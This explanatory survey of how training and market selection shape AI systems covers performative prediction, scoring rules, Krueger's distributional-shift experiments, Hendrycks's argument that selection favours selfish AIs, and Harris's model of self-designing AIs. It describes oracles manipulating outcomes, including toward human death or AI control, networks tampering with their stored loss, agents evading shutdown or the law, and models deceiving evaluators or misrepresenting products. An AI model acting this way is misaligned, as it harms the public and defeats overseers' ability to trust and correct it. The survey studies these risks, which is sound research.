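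### How far apart can they be?

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the settings of a stable model and an optimal one can differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. If a model has little influence, the two are therefore close. For the concert forecasts with squared error, the limit is 0.6 and the actual difference is 0.25, because the optimal forecast under squared error is 100%. (Concerts then sell out 90% of the time.)

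A stable model can nevertheless be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen even when the stable model is unique, and that its loss can exceed the optimal model's by any amount. Suppose the probability of selling out in the concert example is instead 0.2 + 0.6q, so that the stable forecast is 50%. Its expected squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 100% has an expected error of only 0.20, because 80% of concerts then sell out, and a forecast of 0% has the same error because 80% then fail to sell out. Every other forecast has a lower expected error than 50%, yet retraining leads to 50% from any starting point.

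Selection can likewise bring a population to a stable equilibrium where mean fitness is at a minimum. Low mean fitness is bad for the population, but a high prediction loss here means only that the forecaster has left the event hard to predict. Fans, for example, are not obviously better off if every concert predictably sells out.

### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), also by Treutlein and Hudson, examines how far a score-maximising forecaster will depart from its beliefs. For an event with two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast, unless it is 0 or 100%, satisfies

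q − f(q) = f′(q)·r(q).

The left side is the forecast's error. On the right, f′(q) is how strongly the forecast affects the event's probability, and r(q) depends only on the scoring rule. For the log score, r(q) is q(1 − q)·ln(q/(1 − q)).

An honest forecast can be the best one only if the right side is zero. This requires either that the forecast have no influence at that point or that r(q) be zero, which for the log score happens only at 50%. If f is drawn at random from a smooth range of possibilities, the probability of this is zero. The result holds even when there is only one fixed point, as in the concert example.

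The post explains the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader who already holds many contracts that pay out if an event happens. If buying more contracts at slightly too high a price persuades others to make the event happen, the trader's gain on the old contracts may exceed the small loss on the new ones.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to choose a scoring rule with a small r(q). The size of r(q) can reach 0.5 for squared error but only about 0.22 for the log score, and for some exponential rules it is a constant 1/K, where K can be arbitrarily large. With K = 60, the best concert forecast is 77.5%, one percentage point above the 76.5% of concerts that sell out. But this rule penalises the same small error about 22,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A human forecaster would need extremely uneven payments, and a program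 trained on such scores might learn very little about events with probabilities near 50%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every rule that guarantees small errors for two outcomes has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the forecaster's influence is weak, the smallest error any rule can guarantee is roughly proportional to that influence.

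They also simulated forecasters who maximised a quadratic score, equivalent to squared error, for events with five outcomes. In 948 randomly generated cases, the forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities that resulted from it and 0.15 away from the fixed point. These are toy cases in which probabilities respond linearly to the forecast, and the average influence was about as strong as in the concert example. The errors would be much smaller for a forecaster whose readers mostly ignore it. However, influence alone predicted the size of the error poorly, because the location of the fixed point mattered more.

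### Why ignoring influence may be desirable

The stop-gradient leaves the concert forecaster with a score of −0.562 when −0.434 was available. Demski argues that we want this from a predictor, despite the worse score, because a predictor should fit its predictions to the world rather than change the world to suit them.

The distinction matters for proposals to build an AI oracle, a system that answers questions but does not act on goals of its own. If an oracle maximises its score and can influence events through its answers, it has reason to use that influence to raise its score. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* warns that very predictable worlds might include ones in which people are dead or under an AI's control.

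Oesterheld and colleagues use the newspaper and the bank to show the problem on a smaller scale. In their example, a published probability q leads to a run with probability

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected log score, −0.325. The forecast that maximises the expected score is about 97%, which causes a run 94% of the time and scores −0.252. The best low forecast, about 5%, scores −0.301. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to cause a bank run, even though its scoring rule treats runs and quiet days alike.

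A learner that corrects its forecasts toward what happens settles at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above 60%, without aiming for the run. Treutlein and Hudson give two reasons to prefer such a learner. Its forecasts report its real beliefs, so readers can base decisions on them, and it does not choose among fixed points to serve any goal. Where it settles depends on accidents such as its starting point, which gives some protection against a system with bad aims but does not help the bank's customers if the learner happens to start at 70%. Treutlein and Hudson consider it safest to ask an oracle only about things it cannot influence.

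Traders in a prediction market can ignore their joint influence on the outcome without anyone designing the market that way. Suppose 100 traders each submit a concert forecast, the site publishes the average, and each trader receives a log score. One trader can barely move the average, just as one carrier of the gas gene hardly affects the air, so each does best to report almost exactly what it expects to happen. At equilibrium they all say 75.3%, and 75.2% of concerts sell out. If they all agreed to say 95.3%, each would have a better score. But a single trader could then do better still by switching to about 87%, so the agreement would unravel as helping does in the prisoner's dilemma.

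Decisions differ from predictions because a good decision must take its own effects into account. Suppose that a bank sets interest rates based on its estimate of default risk, and that the share of borrowers who default is 5% plus half of that estimate. If the bank keeps retraining its model, the estimate settles at 10%, which matches the actual default rate. The bank's records will seem to confirm that these borrowers were risky, although its own rates caused half of the defaults. The bank would do better to predict honestly how many borrowers would default at each possible rate, and then use those predictions to choose a rate. The predictions should still fit the facts, because a bank that misjudges the effect of its rates can't choose well. Demski similarly suggests that optimising in one direction only, from world to belief, may be a necessary part of acting effectively.

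It is harder to ensure that a program keeps ignoring its influence. Treutlein and Hudson caution that a trained model may pursue a different objective on new questions, even if its training rewarded the right behaviour. Selection among learning methods can also undo the effect of the stop-gradient. If engineers test many methods and keep whichever accumulates the least loss, they will favour methods that account for their own influence, because in the concert example those would beat a method that settled at 75%.

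## Which agents training selects: gradient descent and populations compared (2019–2026)

Engineers usually make an AI system by training one neural network, a program whose output depends on many adjustable parameters. In gradient descent, the training program repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss on some examples. There is no population and there are no obvious rivals, so gradient descent may not share the faults of natural selection.

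### One network and one loss

The toxic gas gene spreads because it harms its rivals as well as its carriers. Gradient descent takes this kind of harm inside a network into account, because a parameter's gradient measures how the whole network's loss changes with that parameter. If increasing the parameter improves one part's contribution and worsens another's, the gradient includes both effects.

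In the hawk-dove game, selection stops when half the population are hawks, but gradient ascent on the mean payoff would keep reducing the share of hawks until none were left.

With small enough steps, gradient descent on a fixed set of examples keeps reducing the loss until the gradient reaches zero. The network may stop at a mediocre solution, as Wright's populations could stop on a low peak, but every step toward it lowers the same loss function.

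Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, draws a related contrast. Evolution selects among whole learners. A human brain may make more than a billion updates in 20 years, nearly all of which vanish at death, and only then do gene frequencies shift slightly. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large model instead of dividing it among millions of small ones and breeding from the best. Pope's target is the idea that AI capabilities will jump suddenly because human ones did, but the contrast also bears on rivalry. If training adjusts a single learner, no other learner is present for it to harm. (Companies do choose among finished systems, but that happens outside training.)

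### Parts of a network as rivals

The rivals might instead be parts of the same network, and Demski has used the lottery ticket hypothesis to suggest what these parts could be. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018 that a large, randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that could have learned the task about as well if trained alone. They found such "winning tickets" by training a network, deleting its smallest parameters, resetting the others to their starting values and training again. Perhaps training works partly by strengthening promising subnetworks at the expense of others.

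The hypothesis says that good subnetworks exist, which is not evidence that they compete. But a simple model shows how they could. Suppose a network should output 1, and its output is the sum of two parts' contributions, c₁ and c₂. Each part has two layers, and its contribution is the product of a parameter in each. If the two parameters start out equal, gradient descent in very small steps gives

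dc_i/dt = k_i·c_i·(1 − c₁ − c₂),

where k_i measures how strongly part i responds to the input. The bracket is the error that remains. Both parts grow by using it up, as microbes in a tank grow by using up a nutrient. If both contributions start at 0.001 and the first part responds twice as strongly, it ends up supplying 97% of the output.

The parts compete, because any error that one part removes is no longer there for the other to remove. But the loss falls throughout. A parameter change that damaged the other part's contribution would increase the error, so gradient descent would reverse it.

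Older learning systems suffered from harmful competition between parts. Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) describes the classifier systems that John Holland began developing in the 1970s, in which small rules could activate one another. When an output succeeded, the rules that produced it received money and passed some back to the rules that had activated them. Parasitic rules could accumulate money by activating useful rules without contributing anything. One group of researchers gave up on paying individual rules and instead evolved whole sets of rules, with selection keeping or discarding each set as a whole.

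Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a network, also passes credit back along chains. The essay calls it essentially the correct version of what Holland's payments were meant to do. On this account, the parasites came from a faulty way of assigning credit, so competition between parts need not produce them.

### Making the next example easier

Backpropagation assigns credit correctly only for effects included in the calculation. In *Partial Agency*, Demski considers a network that trains on one example after another, and whose answer to one example can change the next. Suppose a behaviour increases the loss on the current example by 0.1 but makes the next one easier, reducing its loss by 1. Gradient descent weakens the behaviour because of the 0.1 increase. The gradient for the next example leaves out the network's influence on that example (a stop-gradient), so the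 lower loss strengthens whatever produced the good answer, but not the behaviour that made the example easier.

The same part of the network could, by chance, both make examples easy and answer them. Demski argues that this would be fragile, because other parts can give the easy answer too. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that parts share the credit for an improvement of 0.3, and that a part loses 0.2 by manipulating the examples to make them easy. A part that manipulates the examples and gets all the credit gains 0.1 overall. If a second part answers the easy examples equally well, each gets 0.15 in credit, so the first loses 0.05 overall while the second, which Demski compares to a parasite, gains 0.15. The manipulation then fades, and eventually the easy examples disappear too.

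Here the parasites prevent the network from reaching a lower total loss. The network behaves like the population in the prisoner's dilemma, but its designers are probably glad that it fails, because they want it to predict the data rather than alter them.

Demski presents the argument as intuition and asks whether anyone can formalise it. The claim that the gradient is missing is firmer, because it follows directly from the calculation. How often parasites would break up an accidental overlap is an empirical question. The argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions and usually gives earlier actions credit for later rewards.

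One commenter pointed out that a network that has learned to pursue its own goals could try to change the current example's recorded answer, or the place in the computer's memory that stores the loss. This would be short-sighted in Demski's sense, since it sacrifices nothing for later examples, but it would still be manipulation. Demski agreed that being short-sighted is different from not manipulating. He had also noted that parasites offer less protection against a goal-directed part, because few other parts would have the information needed to exploit its strategy.

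### Would a population be less short-sighted?

A commenter, Ofer, suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of programs and breed from the best scorers, would tend to produce programs that sacrifice current performance for later gains. Ofer later tried to support this with an example. In round one the correct answers are random, so no program can beat chance. But the predictions of programs with a high value of one parameter make round two's examples easier. Ofer expected these programs to do better in round two and so to multiply.

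Demski replied that if the whole population sees the same examples, round two is easier for every program. The helpful programs gain no advantage over their rivals, so their share of the population stays the same, as it would for a gene that cleaned the air for everyone. Ofer agreed and withdrew the claim.

The result can be different if the programs don't share data, and each has its own stream of data and bears the consequences of its own behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested such populations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020).

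### Krueger's tests

"Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in a program's data that the program itself causes. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments in which a program could improve its score by causing such a shift, though its designers don't want it to. They call this incentive hidden if the program learns as though it did not exist, and revealed if the program learns to follow it.

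In the prediction test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, and the loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average total loss of 2 per step, while always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number reduces it to about 1.25.

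The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move, which it cannot see. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Permanent cooperation therefore earns 0.5 more per step than permanent defection (0 versus −0.5). The program learned by a gradient method that counts only the current reward, so the designers intended it to defect.

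Programs trained singly almost never learned to exploit the future benefit in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many programs together. Every few steps, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and randomly changes how fast the programs learn. The loss and rewards stayed the same, and programs were selected for copying based only on their latest step. Large populations still often learned to cooperate, or to predict more than 0.5, especially when copying was frequent. The populations in the prisoner's dilemma test contained 10, 100 or 1,000 programs.

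Copying can favour cooperation because each program has its own copy of the environment. A program that has been cooperating collects the benefit itself, so over several steps it tends to outscore one that has been defecting. Cooperation can persist even when copying happens after every step, as an example with five programs shows. All five have been cooperating when program 1 switches to defection:

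| Step | Program 1 | Program 2 | Programs 3–5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, +0.5 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | defects, −0.5 | defects, +0.5 | cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 |
| 3 | defects, −0.5 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces 2 |
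| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | a cooperator replaces 2 |

In steps 4 and 6, a cooperator earns −1 because it has just taken over an environment where the last move was a defection. From step 7 onward, all five programs cooperate and earn 0. Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps and say that the cycle then repeats, but with these rewards the defectors die out. Defecting raises a program's reward for one step, then lowers the reward of whichever program occupies the same environment next.

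In one of two further experiments that separated possible causes, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a gradient method that maximised total reward. Cooperation again appeared, but only when the total covered more than one step. Cooperation can therefore appear without a population of rivals, if an outer layer of training scores longer stretches of behaviour.

The other experiment had no outer layer and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. If the previous move were cooperation as often as defection, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. However, when a program usually repeats its last move, cooperating mostly earns 0 and defecting mostly earns −0.5, so cooperation can look just as good. The program mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when Krueger and colleagues chose a particular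 starting point. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

### Moving the programs around

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of cooperating goes to the next occupant. If the programs are well mixed and a share x of the previous occupants cooperated, a cooperator scores x − 1 on average and a defector x − 0.5. Defectors average 0.5 more whatever the value of x, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so copying the best scorers favours them. Krueger and colleagues likewise explain that swapping reduces the relative fitness of cooperation.

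Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of programs trained individually. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a population that small, the next occupant may often be a copy of the previous one. If so, some of the benefit would go to relatives, as in Hamilton's rule.

These results fit Demski's reply to Ofer. A program that improves its data may gain an advantage if the data are private, but not if the whole population shares them. Context swapping makes private data shared again. Selection tends not to act on shared benefits, which is harmful in the gas example, but context swapping uses this tendency to keep programs from putting effort into changing their surroundings.

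The remedy failed in a more complicated test. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and how often they came back depended on how much the top article interested them. A small network learned to predict their clicks. Population-based training with 20 networks improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Often only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps.

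Some of the extra shift might come from better recommendations. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks at equal accuracy, and found that population-based training caused more shift above 60% accuracy and less below it. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift, probably because the copies of the service had diverged and a network moved to another copy faced different users.

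The simple tests are strong evidence that changing the training method can change which strategy a program learns, even with the same rewards, but they don't show much about how often this happens in practice. This is because the prisoner's dilemma program had only one adjustable parameter, and the news service was built so that its users would change however the network was trained.

### Reinforcement learning and the replicator equation

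Reinforcement learning has a closer mathematical link to selection, and the rivals in this case are possible actions. Suppose a program chooses among several answers to a question. Its policy gives answer a the probability

π_a = e^(θ_a) / (sum of all e^(θ_b)),

where θ_a is an adjustable parameter. This formula is called a softmax. If answer a earns the reward r_a, and r_mean is the average reward under the current policy, the slope of the average with respect to θ_a is π_a·(r_a − r_mean).

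Ordinary policy gradient follows this slope. Natural policy gradient first corrects for how strongly the probabilities respond to each parameter, which leaves the simple rule dθ_a/dt = r_a. Each e^(θ_a) then grows at the rate r_a, just as a type's numbers grow at its fitness, and the answer's share of the total obeys

dπ_a/dt = π_a·(r_a − r_mean).

This is the replicator equation, with reward as fitness. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives the derivation and describes ordinary policy gradient as a "warped" version of the same process. The warping matters most for rare answers. If a correct answer earning 1 has a probability of 1% and an incorrect answer earning 0 has a probability of 99%, ordinary policy gradient initially raises the correct answer's probability about 50 times more slowly than the replicator equation would.

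When natural policy gradient takes separate steps, it matches the frequency rule for alleles. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes each step as multiplying every action's probability by e^(ηQ), where η is the step size and Q is the action's value, and dividing by the sum of the results. If η is about 0.095, an action with a value of 1 has a "fitness" of 1.1 and an action with a value of 0 has a fitness of 1. If the first action has a probability of 20% and all the others have a value of 0, one step raises its probability to 21.6%, like the allele in the bacteria.

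Q includes the later rewards the program would receive if it kept its current policy. An action that reduces immediate reward can therefore become more probable if it leads to higher rewards later, which is why Demski treats reinforcement learning separately from prediction.

The link extends less exactly to methods in practical use. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that an idealised version of proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training method, takes the replicator form as its steps become very small, with estimated values in place of true ones. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) adapts the replicator rule to neural networks. The simple derivation gives every answer its own parameter, but in a network many actions depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing one action also changes the probabilities of others.

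None of this makes reinforcement learning harmful in the way selection can be. If rewards are constant, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance in reward, as in the simplest case of Fisher's theorem, and the policy concentrates on the best answers. Selection becomes harmful when the spread of one type changes the fitness of others, and the replicator equation alone does not determine whether that happens.

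### Gradient descent as simulated evolution

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) makes the broader claim that many gradient methods faithfully simulate Darwinian evolution if one adds the right kind of random noise. Whitelam and colleagues showed in 2021 that randomly mutating a network's parameters can approximate gradient descent with noise, but they took their rule for accepting mutations from physics, whereas Grimmer starts from population genetics.

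Imagine asexual organisms whose genes are a list of numbers, like a network's parameters. Each offspring differs slightly from its parent at random. If one follows a small cluster of similar organisms, selection moves the cluster's average by

variance × slope of log fitness.

This is a gradient step, with the cluster's variance as the step size. Mutation widens the cluster every generation. To keep it narrow, Grimmer follows a randomly chosen part of it, whose average will differ a little from that of the whole. The noise this adds must have the variance

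W = μ² − (V_new − V_old),

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds and V is the variance of the cluster. If μ² is 0.0001 and the step size falls from 0.010 to 0.009, W is 0.0011. The step size cannot rise by more than μ² in a generation, because W cannot be negative.

One can then reconstruct the evolution of the whole population by combining the histories of its clusters, each weighted by its accumulated growth. Grimmer proves that this reconstruction is exact if one tracks every cluster fully, however one divides the population.

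But the proof assumes that an organism's fitness does not depend on how common its competitors are, because otherwise one could not follow the clusters separately. This assumption excludes the gas gene, the prisoner's dilemma and every other case in this history where a type spreads by harming its rivals. Grimmer therefore shows that gradient descent resembles selection when fitness does not depend on competitors' frequency, and the result gives no reason to expect training to drive anything to extinction. A single training run also follows just one cluster, so competition between clusters appears only when one combines many runs.

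Ordinary training doesn't usually add this noise, and Adam, one of the most popular training methods, needs further changes to match selection. Adam has momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in the direction of past gradients even when the current gradient is zero. Selection cannot do this, so Grimmer's version uses past gradients only to amplify a current one. Grimmer tested it on the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-variable problem with a narrow, curving ridge. Both the original and altered Adam climbed the ridge, while a simpler method that fitted the evolutionary rules mostly wandered at random. The altered method can therefore work, but the test doesn't show how it would perform in training a large network.

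### When rewards depend on rivals

A training method can compare answers without making its target relative. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a language model writes several answers to the same question. The method scores each answer and subtracts the group's average score. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the other three score 0, the correct answer's adjusted score is +0.75 and the others' are −0.25.

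If each answer's reward depends only on that answer, subtracting the average reward does not change the average direction of training, even though it seems to make the answers compete. With four answers, the update is on average three quarters as large as it would be without the subtraction. The main effect of the subtraction is to reduce noise.

GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of scores in the group. On right-or-wrong questions that the model answers correctly with probability p, this gives an improvement in p a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), at least when groups are large. Raising p from 1% to 2% therefore counts several times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. GRPO then follows the gradient of a fixed function, the sum over questions of 2·arcsin(√p), which rises whenever the model gets better at any question without getting worse at another.

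Ranking answers against one another can remove the fixed target. Suppose a model can answer in three styles, and the quality of each answer is partly a matter of luck:

| Style | Quality | Average quality | Which style it usually beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | always 5 | 5.0 | wild, 55% of the time |
| Bold | 6 (60% of answers) or 0 | 3.6 | steady, 60% of the time |
| Wild | 7 (45% of answers) or 1 | 3.7 | bold, 67% of the time |

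The steady style takes over if the reward is quality itself. If answers are instead rewarded for beating another of the model's answers, bold answers gain on steady ones, despite their lower average quality. Wild answers then gain on bold ones, and steady answers on wild ones. Under the replicator equation, the shares of the three styles cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, and no score for the styles can predict where training will end. Ranking avoids this problem if the better style always wins, because the answers are then ranked in order of quality.

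Rewards also become relative when agents play one another. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the policy gradient for such games. Each move's parameter changes in proportion to the move's probability times (Q − v), where Q is now the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy and v is the player's average payoff. The calculation treats the opponent's strategy as fixed, even if the opponent is a copy of the player and will change in the same way.

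A program that learns hawk-dove by playing against its own copy ends up fighting half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5, because its gradient treats the copy as fixed and so follows the individual gain from fighting. If the gradient included the copy's change, the program would learn never to fight and would earn 1. Training one network by gradient descent gives the same result here as selection because both leave out how the opponent's change affects the payoff.

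In some games, learning increases a fixed function, though not necessarily a desirable one. In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes strategy, a single function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) proves that, in a class of these games, a version of natural policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching alone. The upper bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it.

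The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game. In the version used earlier, a player who stops helping always gains 1, so the potential function is the number of players who don't help. Learners that increase this function reach its maximum when neither player helps, and each then earns 2 less than if both had helped.

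## Competition among AI systems and their developers (2023–2026)

Once developers release an AI system, it competes with others for users. People buy some systems and abandon others, and developers copy the features of those that succeed. Several writers have asked whether this selection among whole systems will favour ones that harm people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry in his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution". He argued that if digital minds could copy themselves, those that only worked might crowd out those that spent resources on things people value, such as play.

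### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three. Companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and adopt some far more widely than others. A system does not have to reproduce itself, because rival companies also pass on its features when they imitate it.

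Some features that help an AI system spread, such as accuracy, are good for its users, but others may not be. A system can gain an advantage by appearing useful without being so, by becoming awkward to switch off, or by acquiring resources. Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents different limits. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the options of one told "don't break the law", plus some profitable illegal ones.

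Suppose this gives the first kind of agent a 5% advantage in each round of copying, the same as the toxic gas gene had. If companies replaced their agents every week, these agents would go from 1% to 99% of the population in the same 188 rounds, or less than four years. The harm to the public would not slow their spread, because companies compare agents by profit.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Hendrycks adds that competition would not benefit the AIs either, since arms races often use up resources without leaving anyone better off.

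The three conditions are so easy to meet that they predict little. They imply that some kinds of AI will become more common, but which kinds depends on what buyers and developers reward.

### Breeding instead of wild selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply on this point in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many docile and obedient dogs. Aggression may help a dog in the wild, but breeders often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from mating. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses the winners.

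They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development differs from typical biological evolution in at least three:

- Designers can make large, planned changes, whereas mutations are mostly small and undirected.
- Companies borrow ideas from many competitors, so lines of descent become tangled.
- People decide which systems to build, release and withdraw.

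Boudry and Friederich consider the third the most important. They call an AI system domesticated if people control its reproduction, but such a system can still be dangerous. An army could breed lethal AI weapons, much as some breeders have produced vicious dogs.

Competition between companies might still produce results that nobody chose. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial pressure. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But passengers avoid unsafe airlines to protect themselves, whereas a company that buys a deceptive AI sales agent gains from the deception that harms its customers. Preventing such harm would have to depend more on regulation or liability.

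A clever AI might also work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with selfish aims to hide is already selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. Natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

This reply works for the case of a scheming AI, but a breeder can mistake a harmful trait for a good one even when no scheming is involved, as when a breeder selects hens that lay well because they injure their cage-mates. The outcome depends on whether the selector can observe the harm and has a reason to care about it.

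Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Selection among these AIs could favour dominance and self-preservation, as it often does among wild animals. They add that very intelligent AIs might instead plan their own evolution, in which case selection would again not be blind.

### Kind motives and reproductive cost

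Hendrycks's use of "selfish" also conflates the effects of behaviour with the motives for it. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whereas in everyday speech an altruistic act is one done out of concern for somebody else. A parent who looks after a child out of concern raises their own fitness by doing so. A babysitter who works long hours purely for the money may help a stranger's child to survive while having fewer children of their own.

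Selection acts against a kind motive only when the motive makes an AI reproduce less. If people prefer to keep and copy AIs that care about human welfare, caring will raise an AI's fitness. Hendrycks's suggestion that the most successful AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans therefore does not follow.

An AI that only pretended to care about people might do even better, since it could cheat whenever cheating was safe. But it would need to understand its situation and deceive people consistently, and developers may be able to remove selfish systems before they can do this. An AI that did care could also compete hard when it had to and help people later.

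### Programs that design their successors

Boudry and Friederich left open what would happen if AIs took over their own design. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, published by Kenneth Harris in April 2026, models a version of this scenario in which each program designs its successors, but people still decide how much computing power those successors get. A program's fitness is the amount its successors get. Programs never return to an earlier design, so their history forms a branching tree.

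Mean fitness does not necessarily rise in this model. It can fall toward zero if each program designs only one kind of successor and each successor is less fit than its parent, because selection then has no variation to act on.

It can also fall when there are rivals. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but its successors, and all of theirs, have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Each program starts with one unit of computing power:

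| Generation | A's line | B's line | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 3 | 32 | 1.91 |

In the first generation, selection alone would raise mean fitness by 0.5, as in Fisher's theorem. But redesign lowers it by 1.25, because most of the computing power goes to A's unfit successors. Although A starts out three times as fit, B's line eventually takes over. Harris measures this long-run success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line grows per generation. It is 1 for A and 2 for B.

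Harris proves that mean fitness settles at the highest reachable value under two extra assumptions. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, called η-locking, is that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, one that has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies.

If a tenth of each program's successors in the example are locked copies, A's first locked copies have 0.3 units of computing power, and this triples every generation. By the fourth generation they have 8.1 units, more than B's whole line, and mean fitness then approaches 3. Locking works because it preserves every good design, no matter how badly its other successors turn out.

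Under the weaker assumption that each program has a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, mean fitness may fluctuate for ever. The result also fails without the upper limit, even with locking. A new program may then be so fit that its line outgrows all earlier ones, while most of its own successors are useless, and this can happen repeatedly.

### When evaluators can be fooled

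High fitness is good for people only if they allot computing power wisely. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two independently evolving contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Under the same two assumptions, both contributions rise to the highest values they can reach, regardless of which is larger. If capability can add at most 4 and deception at most 1, fitness settles at 5, and people get programs that are as capable and as deceptive as they can be.

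The relative sizes of the two fitness gains would matter if programs had to choose between useful work and impressing evaluators, though Harris's model does not require them to. Suppose a program has ten units of effort to divide between them. Each unit of useful work adds 1 to its fitness, and each unit spent on impressing evaluators adds 1.2. The fittest program spends all ten on impressing evaluators and scores 12, compared with 10 for useful work alone, so mean fitness would reach its maximum as usefulness fell to zero.

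Harris suggests allocating computing power to programs by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still find ways to score well without being useful, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular.

Harris's model leaves out the harm that one AI does to another. Each program's fitness is fixed, whatever its rivals do, so nothing like the gas gene can arise. The danger in the model is that selection will maximise the wrong quantity.

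### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to a real market. Batu El and James Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, speeches for real election candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

Each model wrote two messages about the same subject. Another language model then played an audience of 20 characters, some of them from films, who chose between the messages. El and Zou trained each model to produce messages like the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

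They then compared trained and untrained models on new subjects, and used a further language model to check the messages for problems. The results for text feedback include:

| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Problem checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
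| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |

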